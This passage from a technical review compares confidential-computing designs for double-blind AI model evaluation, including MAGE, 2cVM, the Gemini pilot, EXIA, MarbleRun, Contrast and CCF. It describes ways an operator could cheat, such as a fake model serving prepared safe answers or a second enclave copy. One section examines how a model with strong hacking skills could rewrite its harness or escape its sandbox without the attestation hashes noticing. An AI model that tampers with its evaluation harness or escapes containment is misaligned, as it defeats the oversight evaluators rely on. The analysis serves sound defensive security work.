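On a laptop with an Intel Core i5 processor, deriving one measurement took about 21.7 microseconds, averaged over 10,000 runs. The number of entries doesn't affect this time as long as they fit on one page, because M has to hash the whole page anyway. A group of 10,000 enclaves would need 118 pages, or 472 KB. The time and space needed are trivial compared with the time it takes to set up an attested connection and the size of a language model's weights.

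### What the proofs cover

Lanckriet, Busi and Devriese (2023), in *πRA*, tested MAGE's logic with a formal model that treats MAGE as a translation between two small mathematical languages. In the source language, programs address each other by name and no attacker can impersonate them with different code, so the circle never arises. In the target language, programs have only hashes, attestation and MAGE's shared table.

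Their main theorem is that for every attacker on the translated programs, some attacker on the originals produces the same behaviour, apart from a harmless relabelling of printed attestation tokens. Replacing the ideal names with MAGE therefore gives an attacker no new power. They also proved that if no attacker can tell two source programs apart, and both contain the same attested components, no attacker can tell their translations apart. The components must match because the table reveals their hashes to everyone. Lanckriet and colleagues therefore offer guarantees for programs that use attested components, but don't promise that secrets written into a component's own code stay hidden. The weights and test questions should arrive after launch anyway, rather than being written into the code.

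The model assumes a secure channel, with messages safe from replay and from an attacker in the middle, so the proof does not cover the relay attacks on attested TLS.

The analysis also found that MAGE cannot distinguish between copies of an enclave, a weakness Chen and Zhang had not mentioned. Lanckriet and colleagues give the example of a component that returns 5 to the first request and 6 to every later one. A client that sends two requests should never get 5 both times, but it can if an attacker starts a second copy and redirects the second request to it.

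An operator could use a similar trick to get a second attempt at an evaluation. Even if the evaluator writes E to score only one attempt, the operator can start a second copy of E, and M's check of the measurement will pass both times. A session key keeps M connected to the same copy for one session, but it doesn't show that no other copy exists. The evaluator can prevent a second attempt by releasing the questions to only one copy. In larger groups, the members would have to agree on which copies they are using, which Lanckriet and colleagues consider much harder.

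*Cerisier* (Rousseau, Carnier and colleagues, 2026) went further in one respect, with a computer-checked proof. In its example, two enclaves use MAGE's method. One signs the number 42 and the other signs 43, while arbitrary hostile code launches them and carries their messages. The proof establishes that each enclave accepts only the correct number from the other. Each enclave's guarantee assumes the other's, so the proof also has to avoid circular reasoning. It does this with a form of induction in which each assumption applies only to later steps of the program.

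However, the proof concerns two enclaves on one machine, an idealised processor with a different design from SGX. The proof also uses a simplified hash, in which the hash of two joined pieces is their two hashes joined. Rousseau and colleagues say that remote attestation would require changes to both their machine model and their logic. For M and E in separate data centres, the πRA result is more relevant, although it is more abstract.

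### Building M and E together

MAGE removes the third party when the compartments run, but the two developers have to cooperate closely beforehand. Neither can finish its compartment alone:

1. Each developer completes its own code and extracts the 48-byte entry.
2. The developers exchange their enclaves. Each inspects the other's code and derives the other's entry for itself.
3. Both fill their segments with the same entries in the same order, then sign and publish the results.

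Trust in the code comes from the second step, which is a problem when the code is secret. MAGE allows a developer to hand over only its entry and keep the code private, so the model owner could build M to accept E without knowing what E does. This still commits the evaluator to one program, which a developer signature would not, but the evaluator may have chosen a bad program.

The segment contains only measurements, so other launch policy conditions, such as minimum firmware versions, have to go into the ordinary code of M and E. Each party must read the other's source to find them.

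Any change to either compartment's code means repeating most of this process. If the model owner changes the last number of M's toy code from 45 to 46, the shared segment becomes 30 and 19. M's measurement goes from 43 to 99, and E's goes from 53 to 60 even though the evaluator's code is unchanged. The evaluator must rebuild, sign and relaunch E, and update its rule for releasing the questions, which still contains E's old measurement. Replacing weights or questions that arrive after launch doesn't change either measurement.

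Chen and Zhang did this on purpose, because they think an update changes how far the other side should trust a program, so the other side should inspect it again. This rule is reasonable for M and E, since it prevents the model owner from quietly swapping its serving code. But it also applies to a one-line bug fix, and it gives each party a way to delay the other. The segment has plenty of space to list two builds of M, but both must exist when the parties fill it, so they can't include a security patch written later.

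### Moving MAGE to confidential virtual machines

The software Chen and Zhang released extends Intel's development kit for SGX, which is poorly suited to running a large language model. They say the method also extends to AMD's SEV-SNP and to pairs of enclaves on different kinds of hardware. Imamura notes that they give no detailed procedure for SEV-SNP, and that every platform would need its own changes to the tools that build, sign and load an image. If M ran on an AMD chip and E on an Intel one, each would need code for both.

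The arithmetic should be simpler on SEV-SNP than on SGX. AMD's launch digest is already a complete hash after every page, so the intermediate value needs no separate count. If the shared segment were E's last page, M could derive E's measurement in one more step. Controlling the launch is harder. The hypervisor would have to load the segment last, and M would have to predict anything measured after it, such as the processors' starting state. A customer renting a virtual machine from a public cloud may not be able to control the load order or what is measured afterward.

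On Intel TDX, the launch measurement may cover only the firmware, with measurements of the rest of the start-up sequence stored in the runtime registers. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* describes such an arrangement, in which users can add their own measurements to one of the registers.

That suggests a variation on MAGE in which M and E each record the shared segment in the user register and their code in the others. The code's measurements would then not depend on the segment, so the segment could list them directly and neither compartment would need to resume a hash. M would check E's code against the list and E's user register against M's own copy of the segment. The drawback is that the start-up software, rather than the chip, would do the recording, so both parties would have to confirm that it records the segment correctly before any other code can interfere.

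### Exchanging source code instead of hashes

Imamura avoids depending on any one chip's measuring process by having each compartment carry both compartments' source code. M reconstructs E's source, builds E from it, and measures the result. Including the source seems to bring back the circle, because E's source must contain M's, which must contain E's.

The way out is the trick behind a quine, a program that prints its own source. Both programs contain the same block of data, which describes the two programs with placeholders where one refers to the other. They also contain a short function that assembles either program's full source from the block, and inserts the block itself where needed. Kleene's second recursion theorem, a 1938 result in mathematical logic, guarantees that this always works. If $f_M$ and $f_E$ describe what M and E should do when given both sources, then there are sources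 $e_M$ and $e_E$ such that, for every input $x$,

$$\varphi_{e_M}(x) = f_M(e_M, e_E, x), \qquad \varphi_{e_E}(x) = f_E(e_M, e_E, x)$$

where $\varphi_e(x)$ is the result of running source $e$ on $x$. M then obtains E's reference value as $\mu(\beta(e_E))$, where $\beta$ is the build process and $\mu$ is the chip's measurement procedure. Since M must get exactly the artifact that the evaluator deployed, this requires a reproducible build.

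Imamura tried this with two small programs on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's own isolation technology. Each took just under 7 seconds to rebuild the other and derive its measurement, compared with less than a tenth of a second to reconstruct and hash the source. The test covered only the derivation, not an exchange of evidence. The programs were also tiny, whereas M would have to carry all the tools and libraries that go into E, and E would have to carry those for a full model-serving system. An attested build service could do this work in advance and issue a hardware-signed proof that a given measurement came from a given source. If the service ran on a different maker's hardware, M and E would have to trust that maker too.

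Unlike with MAGE, M can see what E's measurement stands for and confirm from the source that E checks M in return. An auditor who obtains either program's source has the source of both. But each party must give the other its complete source, whereas MAGE requires only 48 bytes. This rules the method out if the serving code or the scoring code is secret. Updates are also no easier. Imamura shows how to avoid changing programs that don't refer to a changed one, directly or through others, but M and E refer to each other, so changing either still changes both.

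Another option is to make the two compartments identical. Both parties launch the same image, which contains both the serving and scoring code, and a launch setting determines whether a copy acts as M or as E. Each copy reads its own measurement from its evidence and checks that its peer's measurement matches. The evidence must also include the role, and both parties must check that the code follows the stated role. Here too, each party sees all the code, and any change to it gives both compartments a new measurement.

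These designs need workarounds because the chip measures the list as part of the code. SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP also have fields that whoever launches an enclave can fill in. These fields appear in the evidence but don't change the code's measurement. Putting the list or a hash of it there avoids the circular dependency, but M and E then need some way to evaluate a list that came from outside them.

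## Second position: fix one joint policy before launch

MAGE needs its shared segment because M and E check each other. If the two organisations do the checking from their own machines instead, neither compartment has to contain the other's measurement. The organisations can write the agreed rules in a document outside both programs and load it into one shared environment. Before sending anything secret, each organisation confirms that the environment will enforce those rules.

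### Why fix the policy in advance

The evaluator cannot take its questions back after a leak, so they must be protected from upload until the environment shuts down. If somebody can change the rules during that time, a successful check shows only what the rules were when the check ran. With a fixed policy, nobody can change the rules, so neither party has to worry about an administrator being persuaded, hacked or replaced.

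Thijsman and colleagues use this argument against Azure Confidential Clean Rooms, a Microsoft product that keeps its rules in an outside governance service, where they can be changed by vote. They conclude that such rules give no firm guarantee about future behaviour. The objection is weaker if every change needs both parties' consent, though the parties would still depend on the service that records it.

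A joint policy also lets both sides examine the same document. Under MAGE, the evaluator has to read M's source to find conditions such as a minimum firmware version. With a joint policy, the evaluator can compare the document, byte for byte, with the copy it negotiated. Besides identifying the programs, the policy can set terms such as which of them may read the questions and who receives the output.

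The software underneath can stay the same from one evaluation to the next, so the parties can audit it and compute its reference value once. After that, they only have to agree on a new document for each evaluation.

### What the Commitment Manifest contains

The Two-Way Confidential VM (2cVM), in which an attestation agent supervises M and E in separate sandboxes on one virtual machine, follows this plan. Thijsman and colleagues, who published the design in June 2026, call its manifest the Commitment Manifest. The parties negotiate it before they deploy anything. In the prototype it is a JSON file, a common text format for structured data. For M and E, it could look like this:

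| Part of the manifest | What it records | Possible entry for M and E |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | A name and a stable identifier for each party | The model owner and the evaluator |
| Components | Who supplies each program, and which system functions it may use | M may read files; E may write files |
| Composition | How the programs connect | E calls M's question-answering function |
| Data | Each input and its owner | Weights; test questions |
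| Permissions | Which program may use which input, what it may output, and who gets the output | M uses the weights, E uses the questions, and both parties receive E's score |

Thijsman and colleagues consider the composition entry their main advance over similar systems. Cocos AI's manifest lists the datasets, algorithms and participants, but not how data moves between them. Azure's clean rooms control traffic at the outer boundary, but the programs inside appear to have access to each other's data.

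The manifest does not include a hash of each component's code, so the model owner can submit any program that requests the right system functions. The sandbox limits where that program can send the questions, but the evaluator can't verify that the program is the agreed serving code or that it has loaded the agreed model. A false M could return safe answers prepared in advance and earn a high score.

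The parties could fix this by adding hashes of the code and weights to the manifest and having the agent check them on arrival. The manifest would then contain an accepted-measurement policy for M and E as well as a list of permissions. Both parties would have to finish their code before locking the manifest.

### From the lock to the result

Once the virtual machine has started, one party sends the manifest to the agent. The agent stores it in memory and rejects any later manifest. Changing the manifest requires a full reset, which also erases any code and data the parties have uploaded, because the machine keeps all of it in memory.

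Either party could send the wrong manifest first, or the operator could. This would waste time but expose nothing, provided that each party checks the manifest before uploading. To do so, each runs a program called a connector on its own machine:

1. The connector sends the agent a nonce, $n$.
2. The agent creates a signing key pair inside the virtual machine, unless it already has one. The public half is $pk$.
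3. The agent asks the chip for a report containing $\mathrm{SHA256}(n) \,\|\, \mathrm{SHA256}(pk)$. Each hash is 32 bytes long, so together they exactly fill the 64-byte field.
4. The agent signs the manifest with its private key, then returns the report, the public key, the manifest and the signature.
5. The connector checks AMD's signature on the report, the nonce, and the measurement of the firmware, kernel, sandbox and agent. It confirms that the report contains the hash of $pk$ and that $pk$ verifies the signature on the manifest. Finally, it compares the manifest with the agreed copy.

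The last comparison is essential because the manifest is not part of the launch measurement, so an operator who starts the same image with a more permissive manifest still gets the same measurement and a valid signature. A connector that checked the signatures but not the manifest text would accept the more permissive manifest.

The lock is also enforced only by the agent's code. The chip proves which agent is running, but the parties must check for themselves that this agent never replaces a manifest. In the prototype, the agent is a Python web service that calls several separate tools on a standard Ubuntu system, so the parties have a lot of software to audit.

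After the checks, the parties upload their code and data. The agent quarantines each program while it reads the list of system functions the program imports. If the list differs from the manifest, the agent deletes the program. Otherwise it moves the program into the working directory.

When the last item arrives, the agent joins the components as the manifest specifies and runs them without waiting for another command. Each party can then collect only the outputs that the manifest assigns to it. The sandbox does not inspect their contents, so Thijsman and colleagues suggest that later versions add a filter component, named in the manifest like any other, to check results before they leave. The model owner could supply a filter that lets through only a single number.

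### What the sandbox costs

Thijsman and colleagues tested the sandbox and SEV-SNP memory encryption separately and together on a server with a 16-core AMD processor. Multiplying a matrix by a vector took 6.2 percent longer with both. The sandbox caused 5.4 percentage points of this and the memory encryption less than one. Fully homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, was thousands of times slower on the same kind of task.

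The sandbox slowed databases more. With five million rows in memory, inserting rows and looking them up at random ran at about half the normal speed, and reading the whole table in order ran at about two thirds. SEV-SNP added only about 3 percent overhead. The sandbox has little effect on programs that read memory in sequence, but it slows programs that read it in random order. In a test that did only random reads, they took about 13 times as long once the data no longer fitted in the processor's cache.

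The test closest to M's work used a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. These are the times for 5,000 classifications:

| Version of the program | Ordinary virtual machine | SEV-SNP virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| Native | 2.40 s | 2.89 s |
| Native, with faster but less exact arithmetic | 1.28 s | 1.49 s |
| WebAssembly | 2.70 s | 2.75 s |

Inside the confidential machine, the sandboxed version ran slightly faster than the ordinary native one. But WebAssembly requires arithmetic to give identical results everywhere, which rules out the shortcuts in the middle row. A program that relies on them would take about 84 percent longer in the sandbox. None of these tests used a GPU or a language model, so the overhead of running a real M this way is unknown.

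Checking evidence takes little time. The chip produced a report in about 4.4 milliseconds and handled simultaneous requests one after another, so the last of ten waited about 44 milliseconds. With only two parties, queueing adds little delay.

### What the prototype leaves out

The prototype doesn't verify who is submitting code or collecting results. It accepts whatever participant identifier arrives with the request. Anyone who can reach the agent and knows the evaluator's identifier could therefore download the evaluator's results, or upload a program in the model owner's name.

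It also sends everything unencrypted. The operator carries the network traffic, so it could copy the weights and the questions on their way in, before the chip's memory encryption applies. Thijsman and colleagues say that a production version would need encrypted connections and verified identities, and propose RA-TLS. Given the diversion attacks on it, M and E would need a stronger binding than RA-TLS provides.

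The evidence can also be incomplete, because the prototype reads only what comes from the processor. Many operating systems record the later stages of start-up in a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip found in most PCs. On those systems, the prototype would not properly attest the upper layers of software, which include the agent that enforces the lock.

WebAssembly also currently allows only one component in a joint program to hold a given system interface, so the arrangement in the table above, where M reads files while E writes them, would need an extra tool. If a run crashes partway through, it produces no result and the parties have to start again with a new machine. Nobody has formally audited the code. The prototype shows that the locking and admission steps work, but two organisations could not safely use it with real secrets.

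### The Gemini pilot

A trial with real secrets took place in 2026, using different software. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a small earlier trial from 2024. The AI developer Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute evaluated a model in an enclave on Microsoft's cloud, with an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU. The old public model GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's weights, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. Both sides reviewed and signed the code. The process took 28 minutes with everyone on one call, including 71 seconds to transfer the files and run the test.

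Google announced the later pilot on 27 August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) names four partners. OpenMined, a non-profit, makes PySyft, the software used to submit, approve and run both sides' code. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) was the evaluator. The industry consortium MLCommons supplied the test questions. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran its own evaluation after AVERI's, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

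The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the fastest and cheapest of its family, which Google had made generally available a year earlier. AVERI's questions came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and no model had processed them before. They covered topics such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's institute used private prompts designed to draw out content harmful in its own country.

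Everything ran in one virtual machine on Google Cloud. Intel TDX protected the main memory, and a single H100 ran in its protected mode. Google's model server exchanged messages with the other software through a local channel that does not use the network. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5 percent, a figure from Nvidia's own 2023 measurements of the H100. They found that legal agreements and code review took far more effort than the computing did.

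AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the answers, and had its own staff grade them. The answers therefore left the enclave, whereas in the arrangement with M and E only a score does. According to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a news digest, AVERI then gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score. Because people did the grading, AVERI had little need for secret scoring code, so the pilot mostly tested hiding Google's code from the evaluator, which is half of the secrecy problem.

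### The seven steps

Trask and colleagues set out the procedure as follows:

1. The model owner gathers its weights and serving code, the evaluator gathers its test material and evaluation code, and they confirm that they want to work together.
2. One party launches the enclave and pays for it. The enclave starts with its firmware, drivers, operating system and PySyft.
3. Each party uses the PySyft client to request evidence of the software running in the enclave.
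4. If the two programs have to fit together closely, each party can upload a mock version of its model or benchmark for the other to build against. With a standard interface, they can skip this.
5. Each party uploads its real code and private data. It may redact parts of the code.
6. Each party downloads the other's redacted code, reviews it and sends its approval to the enclave.
7. Once it has both approvals, the enclave runs the code and releases the result to one party or both, as they chose when submitting the code.

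The redactions depend on a tool called syft-restrict. It checks that hidden passages call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data over a network. The evaluator can then approve serving code it has only partly read, on the grounds that the hidden parts cannot send the evaluator's questions out.

The only privilege of the party that launches the enclave is switching it off, so that party can stop an evaluation but cannot read the data or change the result. A model owner acting as host could not easily use the switch to suppress a bad score, because it would have to shut the enclave down before learning the score, but it could still stall an unwanted evaluation until time ran out.

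This procedure fixes less in advance than 2cVM does. The software that the parties check in step 3 runs code only if both approve it, and they settle on the particular code later. They also upload their secrets in step 5, before either has approved the other's program. The evaluator's questions are therefore already inside the enclave while the evaluator is still reading Google's code, and only PySyft keeps that code from running. In 2cVM, each party knows every permitted data flow before it uploads anything, although it may not know what code the other will send.

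### Google's part in the checks

Trask and colleagues disclose three ways the pilot fell short of their design. All three made AVERI more dependent on Google, which the enclave was meant to prevent from accessing the questions.

Running the model using only functions from open-source libraries would have taken Google a large engineering effort, so some proprietary functions remained. As a result, AVERI could not inspect all the code, and the redaction tool could not confine all of it to the agreed list. AVERI knowingly accepted this, so its protection rested partly on the assumption that Google had not hidden anything in the unchecked code that would leak the questions.

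The enclave's operating system was Google's Confidential Space. Its source is open, Google publishes reference values for it, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build uses private signing keys, so nobody outside Google can rebuild an image and get the same measurement. AVERI could confirm that the enclave ran the image Google had published, but it had to rely on Google and those outsiders to connect that image to the public source.

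The most serious shortfall in the pilot was that AVERI depended on Google, another participant, whose own central services signed and verified the attestation report. This contradicts the paper's earlier general description, in which every participant checks the evidence for itself, compares the measurements with values that it or somebody it trusts has derived from source, and depends on neither another participant's verdict nor a central service.

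The paper's main security claim also becomes weaker. Trask and colleagues argue that breaking an enclave's guarantees would require the cloud provider and the chipmaker to collude. But a cloud provider that signs and verifies the report could in principle vouch for a false one without the chipmaker's help, and the provider here also owned the model. The smaller 2024 trial was better in this respect because it used attestation services from Microsoft and Nvidia, neither of which was a party to the evaluation.

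TDX doesn't require this arrangement. Anyone can check the underlying evidence using Intel's certificates, so an evaluator could run its own verifier if the cloud provider passed that evidence on. The evaluator should also choose carefully where to run the check. For step 3, Trask and colleagues suggest Google Colab as one place to run the client, but Colab is another Google service, so an evaluator testing a Google model would do better to use its own computer.

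Isaac and colleagues state without qualification that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. The disclosed facts support only the narrower claim that Google would have had to cheat deliberately to see them, by hiding a leak in its own code or approving false evidence. AVERI would have had trouble detecting such cheating. The pilot was still an improvement on testing through an API, because it made an accidental leak much less likely.

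The pilot also showed that two organisations with real secrets, and their lawyers, could agree on such an arrangement. It is less clear how far this result applies to a new flagship model, because Flash-Lite fitted on one GPU and its weights were worth much less to a thief than those of Google's best models. Trask and colleagues next plan to use a cluster of many machines with encrypted links between them.

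### Whether tampering would break the hash

Trask and colleagues end by speculating about testing models with strong hacking skills. They suggest that if such a model tried to alter its weights, its sandbox or its harness (the software that runs the test), the enclave's hash would stop matching and the instance would halt immediately.

Ordinary attestation does not work this way, because the chip takes the launch measurement once, and in the pilot's procedure the weights and evaluation code arrive after that. PySyft could hash them on arrival and add the result to a runtime register, but the register would record only what the parties uploaded, not later changes to it. A model that rewrote its harness in memory would leave all these values unchanged, as would an administrator who logged in remotely after launch. Even a mismatch would not stop the machine unless some program was checking for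 one and had the power to act.

Some existing protections offer a partial defense. A hash tree over the file system exposes changes on disk, and memory permissions can make the harness's code read-only, but neither helps once the model controls the kernel.

Huang, Kao and colleagues, in *EXIA*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, extend attestation past the launch. They start from the observation that attacks which corrupt a program's memory begin with an unexpected write from outside. Their system therefore records everything that enters the enclave, in order, before the program can read it. If $e_i$ is the $i$-th input, the record after that input is

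$$\mathrm{EIM}_i = H(\mathrm{EIM}_{i-1} \,\|\, H(e_i))$$

where EIM stands for external-input measurement. It is the same kind of chain as a launch measurement, but it continues for as long as the program runs.

On SEV-SNP, the recorder runs at the virtual machine's highest privilege level, the protected program at a lower one, and the operating system lower still. The recorder copies each input into memory that the operating system cannot touch, hashes it, updates the chain and sets a flag. The program reads the input only if the flag is set, then clears the flag so the operating system cannot feed it the same input twice. A malicious input may still take over the program, but by then the recorder has logged it, and the program cannot reach the recorder to erase the entry.

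The user keeps a copy of everything it sends and computes the same chain. If the operator has added, dropped, changed or reordered an input, the two values will differ and the user will know not to trust the answer.

Hashing large inputs was slow in the SEV-SNP prototype, which took 1.51 milliseconds for each 4 KB page. At that rate, hashing enough weights to fill the 80 GB of one H100 would take more than eight hours, though Huang and colleagues expect parallel or hardware-assisted hashing to be much faster. The system slowed inference by 0.5 to 18 percent for small image-recognition models, and the slowdown was smaller when it processed inputs in larger batches.

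A more basic difficulty with M and E is that the verifier must know every input. Huang and colleagues limit their system to public data, single users checking their own inputs, and groups willing to share theirs. In a double-blind evaluation, the evaluator doesn't have the weights and the model owner doesn't have the questions, so neither can compute the whole chain.

Since the chain contains only a hash of each input, the parties could perhaps exchange hashes instead. They would need to hash the questions together with random data so that the model owner could not confirm a guess. Each party could then detect an operator who tampered with the inputs. But neither could tell from a hash whether the other had sent something malicious, such as a weights file designed to exploit a bug in the software that loads it.

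The record also wouldn't reveal a model that attacks its own harness. Every input could be what the parties intended, and the model could still make the harmful write while working on a legitimate question. Huang and colleagues treat faults triggered by expected inputs as reliability problems, which they don't aim to detect. The separation in 2cVM is more useful against this threat than a longer record, because it gives M no way to write to E's memory, whatever M generates. If M escaped the sandbox through a bug, the chip would still sign the same measurement.

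## Third position: let a neutral attested coordinator hold the policy

The agent in 2cVM keeps one manifest until the machine resets, so the parties cannot amend their agreement without starting again. A coordinator also reads its policy from a file, but it runs in its own enclave and can accept a new version under rules the parties chose at the start. M and E stay in separate enclaves, in different data centres if their owners prefer. The coordinator checks each of them against the policy and gives them the certificates they use to recognise each other.

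### Why the circle disappears

MAGE has to work around a circular dependency, since M needs E's measurement and E needs M's. With a coordinator, M and E each need to recognise only the coordinator. The coordinator's measurement doesn't depend on theirs, because the coordinator receives the list of accepted measurements as data after launch.

The toy hash from the first position keeps the last two digits of $7s + b$ at each step. If the coordinator's code is the numbers 7 and 20, its measurement is 69. M's code, 12 and 45, followed by 69 gives a measurement of 72. E's code, 30 and 9, followed by 69 gives 2. The parties give the coordinator a list containing 72 and 2. If the evaluator later changes its 9 to a 10, E's measurement becomes 9, but M stays at 72 and the coordinator at 69. The parties then edit only one entry in the list, whereas under MAGE both would have to rebuild.

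A coordinator can also count enclave instances. Lanckriet and colleagues found that MAGE cannot tell two copies of an enclave apart, so an operator could start a second E to get a second attempt at the evaluation. Edgeless Systems' *Defining a manifest* describes a setting in MarbleRun, a coordinator for SGX enclaves, that limits how many instances of a compartment may join. With a limit of one, a second E would get no certificate and M would reject its connection.

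*Trust Management as a Service* (Gregor, Ozga et al., 2020) describes PALAEMON, an early system of this kind, prompted by two companies with a problem much like that of M and E. One company had written a machine-learning engine, and the other wanted to run it on private training data in a third company's cloud. The software company was not to see the data or the resulting model, and its customer was not to see the code. The software company also wanted to limit how many models the customer could make. PALAEMON holds the policy and the keys, and releases the keys only to programs that pass attestation. Because it ran on the local cluster, it could attest a program in about 15 milliseconds, compared with at least 280 through the online service Intel then operated.

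### Starting M and E under MarbleRun

Edgeless Systems, which makes MarbleRun, calls its coordinator the Coordinator and the compartments Marbles. With M and E as the Marbles, a deployment starts like this:

1. The host launches the Coordinator. It creates a root certificate and an intermediate certificate, and obtains evidence that contains a hash of the root certificate.
2. Each party fetches the evidence and compares the measurement with the value published alongside that MarbleRun release. It also checks that the hash matches the root certificate it received, which rules out a substitute certificate.
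3. One party uploads the manifest, which lists the accepted measurements of M and E, their start-up settings and the users who may change things. The other party confirms that the manifest in force is the one they agreed.
4. The model owner uploads the key for its encrypted weights. The manifest assigns this key to M alone.
5. M starts, creates a temporary key pair and certificate, and puts the certificate's hash in its evidence. It connects to the Coordinator over TLS. The Coordinator compares M's measurement with the manifest and checks that the certificate on the connection matches the evidence.
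6. The Coordinator creates a new key pair and certificate for M, signs the certificate with its intermediate key, and sends them to M along with the key for the weights. E joins in the same way.
7. M and E open a TLS connection in which both show certificates. Each accepts the other because the same intermediate key signed both.

According to Edgeless Systems' *Verifying a deployment*, one command covers the checks in steps 2 and 3. The evaluator should run it on its own computer before uploading anything, because the party that uploaded the manifest could have uploaded a different one.

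M never examines E's evidence here. It relies on E's certificate, which shows that the Coordinator has done so. The sequence doesn't require M to check the Coordinator either. If the operator connected M to an impostor, M would not receive the key for the weights, and M's certificate would chain to a root that neither party had verified.

Step 5 is weak because M's evidence covers its certificate but not the keys of that particular connection. Relay attacks on attested TLS exploit the same omission. An attacker who stole M's temporary key could take M's place in step 5 and obtain both the key for the weights and a certificate that E accepts. A relay on an ordinary connection exposes only that session, so a coordinator needs strong channel binding even more than M and E do.

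### How Contrast tells M from E

Edgeless Systems' other coordinator, Contrast, works with whole virtual machines on SEV-SNP and TDX. It builds on Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines in units called pods, and gives each pod its own confidential virtual machine. These machines all start from the same general-purpose image, so M and E have the same launch measurement.

A separate document lists the container images each pod may run, identified by hash, and the environment variables, storage locations and host requests the pod will accept. Edgeless Systems' *Attestation in Contrast* describes how to check this document. The host places the document's hash in a field that the chip includes in its evidence but leaves out of the launch measurement. When the machine starts, software inside it hashes the document and halts if the hash doesn't match that field. The Coordinator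 then checks the launch measurement against one part of the manifest and the document's hash against another.

A new version of M's serving code therefore changes M's document and one line of the manifest, but not the audited machine image. This also avoids the circular dependency, because neither M's image nor its document has to contain E's measurement.

The parties check Contrast's Coordinator with a command-line program that has the expected reference values built in. Edgeless Systems calls this program the root of trust for the deployment. An evaluator who accepted a copy from the model owner would let the model owner decide which Coordinator passes the check, so each party should obtain and verify its own copy.

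The manifest can also list the identifiers of the individual processors on which the workload may run, which gives the parties some protection against an attacker diverting a connection to a distant copy of M. The parties have to read these identifiers from the machines in person, because an attacker could answer a remote request with the identifier of a machine it had tampered with.

### Who may replace the manifest

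MarbleRun lets the parties choose how much of their agreement can change later. Edgeless Systems' *Manifest and deployment updates* describes manifests that nobody can change, manifests in which certain users may raise a program's minimum security version, and manifests that users may replace completely. If several users hold the role for replacing the manifest, all of them must approve the replacement.

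Edgeless Systems' *Updating a manifest* gives an example with two users, who we can suppose are the model owner and the evaluator. The model owner uploads a new manifest, and the Coordinator keeps the old one in force and reports that one acknowledgement is missing. The evaluator downloads the proposal, reads it, and uploads an identical file under its own certificate. The Coordinator then switches to the new manifest. Either party can cancel before the switch.

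The second upload is meant to prove that the evaluator knows and accepts the contents, but a careless evaluator could send back the file it just downloaded without reading it.

Requiring both parties to approve manifest changes protects them only if the manifest pins exact measurements. The manifest can instead identify M by the model owner's signing key, a product number and a minimum version. The model owner can then sign a new M, and the Coordinator will admit it without any change to the manifest, so the evaluator has no chance to approve or reject it.

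Contrast's rule is much looser. According to Edgeless Systems' *The manifest*, the manifest lists workload owners' keys, and any one of those keys is enough to set a new manifest. If both parties' keys are listed, either party can replace the policy alone. If only the model owner's key is listed, the evaluator has no say. An empty list makes the deployment immutable.

Two parties with separate keys can also undo each other's changes by accident. For example, the evaluator sets a manifest that requires newer firmware. The model owner, still working from the previous manifest, then sets one with a new version of M. The Coordinator accepts it, and the firmware requirement is lost.

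Contrast's atomic-update option prevents this. As Edgeless Systems' *Manifest update* explains, the Coordinator keeps a history of manifests and identifies its latest state by a transition hash. With the option on, the model owner's command includes the last transition hash the owner has seen. Because the history has changed since then, the Coordinator refuses the update. Before trying again, the model owner has to rerun the verification command, which retrieves the current history. For the first manifest, the expected hash is 32 zero bytes.

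The option doesn't give either party a veto. The party making a change decides whether to use it, and even a party that uses it can fetch the latest hash and then deliberately overwrite the other's manifest.

Contrast also accepts updates signed by a key kept elsewhere, for instance in a dedicated hardware module. The parties could therefore require joint approval by listing a single key and splitting it with a two-party signature scheme, so that neither could sign alone. The Coordinator would receive one ordinary signature.

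### What a one-sided change can reach

Contrast's own protection against an untrusted workload owner takes effect after the manifest has changed. Edgeless Systems' *Certificate authority* acknowledges that the organisation running the workload and the one supplying data may distrust each other. So whenever somebody sets a manifest, the Coordinator creates a new intermediate key and, with it, a new mesh CA (certificate authority) certificate, which others use to check each compartment's certificate. E keeps the mesh CA certificate from the manifest under which it joined. If the model owner changes the manifest alone and starts a different M, E will reject the new M's certificate.

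The evaluator's own computer must do the same. Contrast also has a root certificate that stays valid across manifests, but Edgeless Systems advises using it only if the data owner trusts all future updates. An evaluator who relied on it would accept whatever M the model owner introduced next.

Changing the certificates protects data sent over the network but doesn't fully protect data on disk. The Coordinator gives each workload a storage encryption secret derived from a master secret and an identifier in the manifest. According to Edgeless Systems' *Secrets & recovery*, this workload secret stays the same when the manifest changes. A model owner who could set manifests alone could therefore assign E's identifier to its own program, receive E's secret, and decrypt any copy of E's disk it got from the operator. The evaluator can avoid this by keeping its questions only in memory, or by encrypting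 them with a key that Contrast doesn't manage.

### Proposals and ballots in CCF

Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) lets the parties write their own approval rule as a program. *Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Alder and colleagues, 2023) describes a service that runs the same code in several enclaves and records every change in an append-only ledger. Operators run the machines, and a separate group, the consortium members, governs the service. Neither the operators nor any individual member has to be trustworthy.

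The rules are in a JavaScript file called the constitution, which has three main functions. Suppose the model owner and the evaluator are the members and the model owner wants to replace M's accepted measurement:

1. The model owner signs and submits a proposal, a short list of actions with their details. The constitution's `validate` function checks that the proposal is well formed.
2. Each member submits a signed ballot. The ballot is itself a small program that reads the proposal and the current state of the service, and returns true or false.
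3. Whenever a ballot arrives, CCF runs all the ballots again and passes the results to `resolve`, which decides whether the proposal passes, fails or stays open.
4. If the proposal passes, `apply` makes the change.

The proposer can withdraw at any time before acceptance, according to Microsoft's *Proposing and Voting for a Proposal*.

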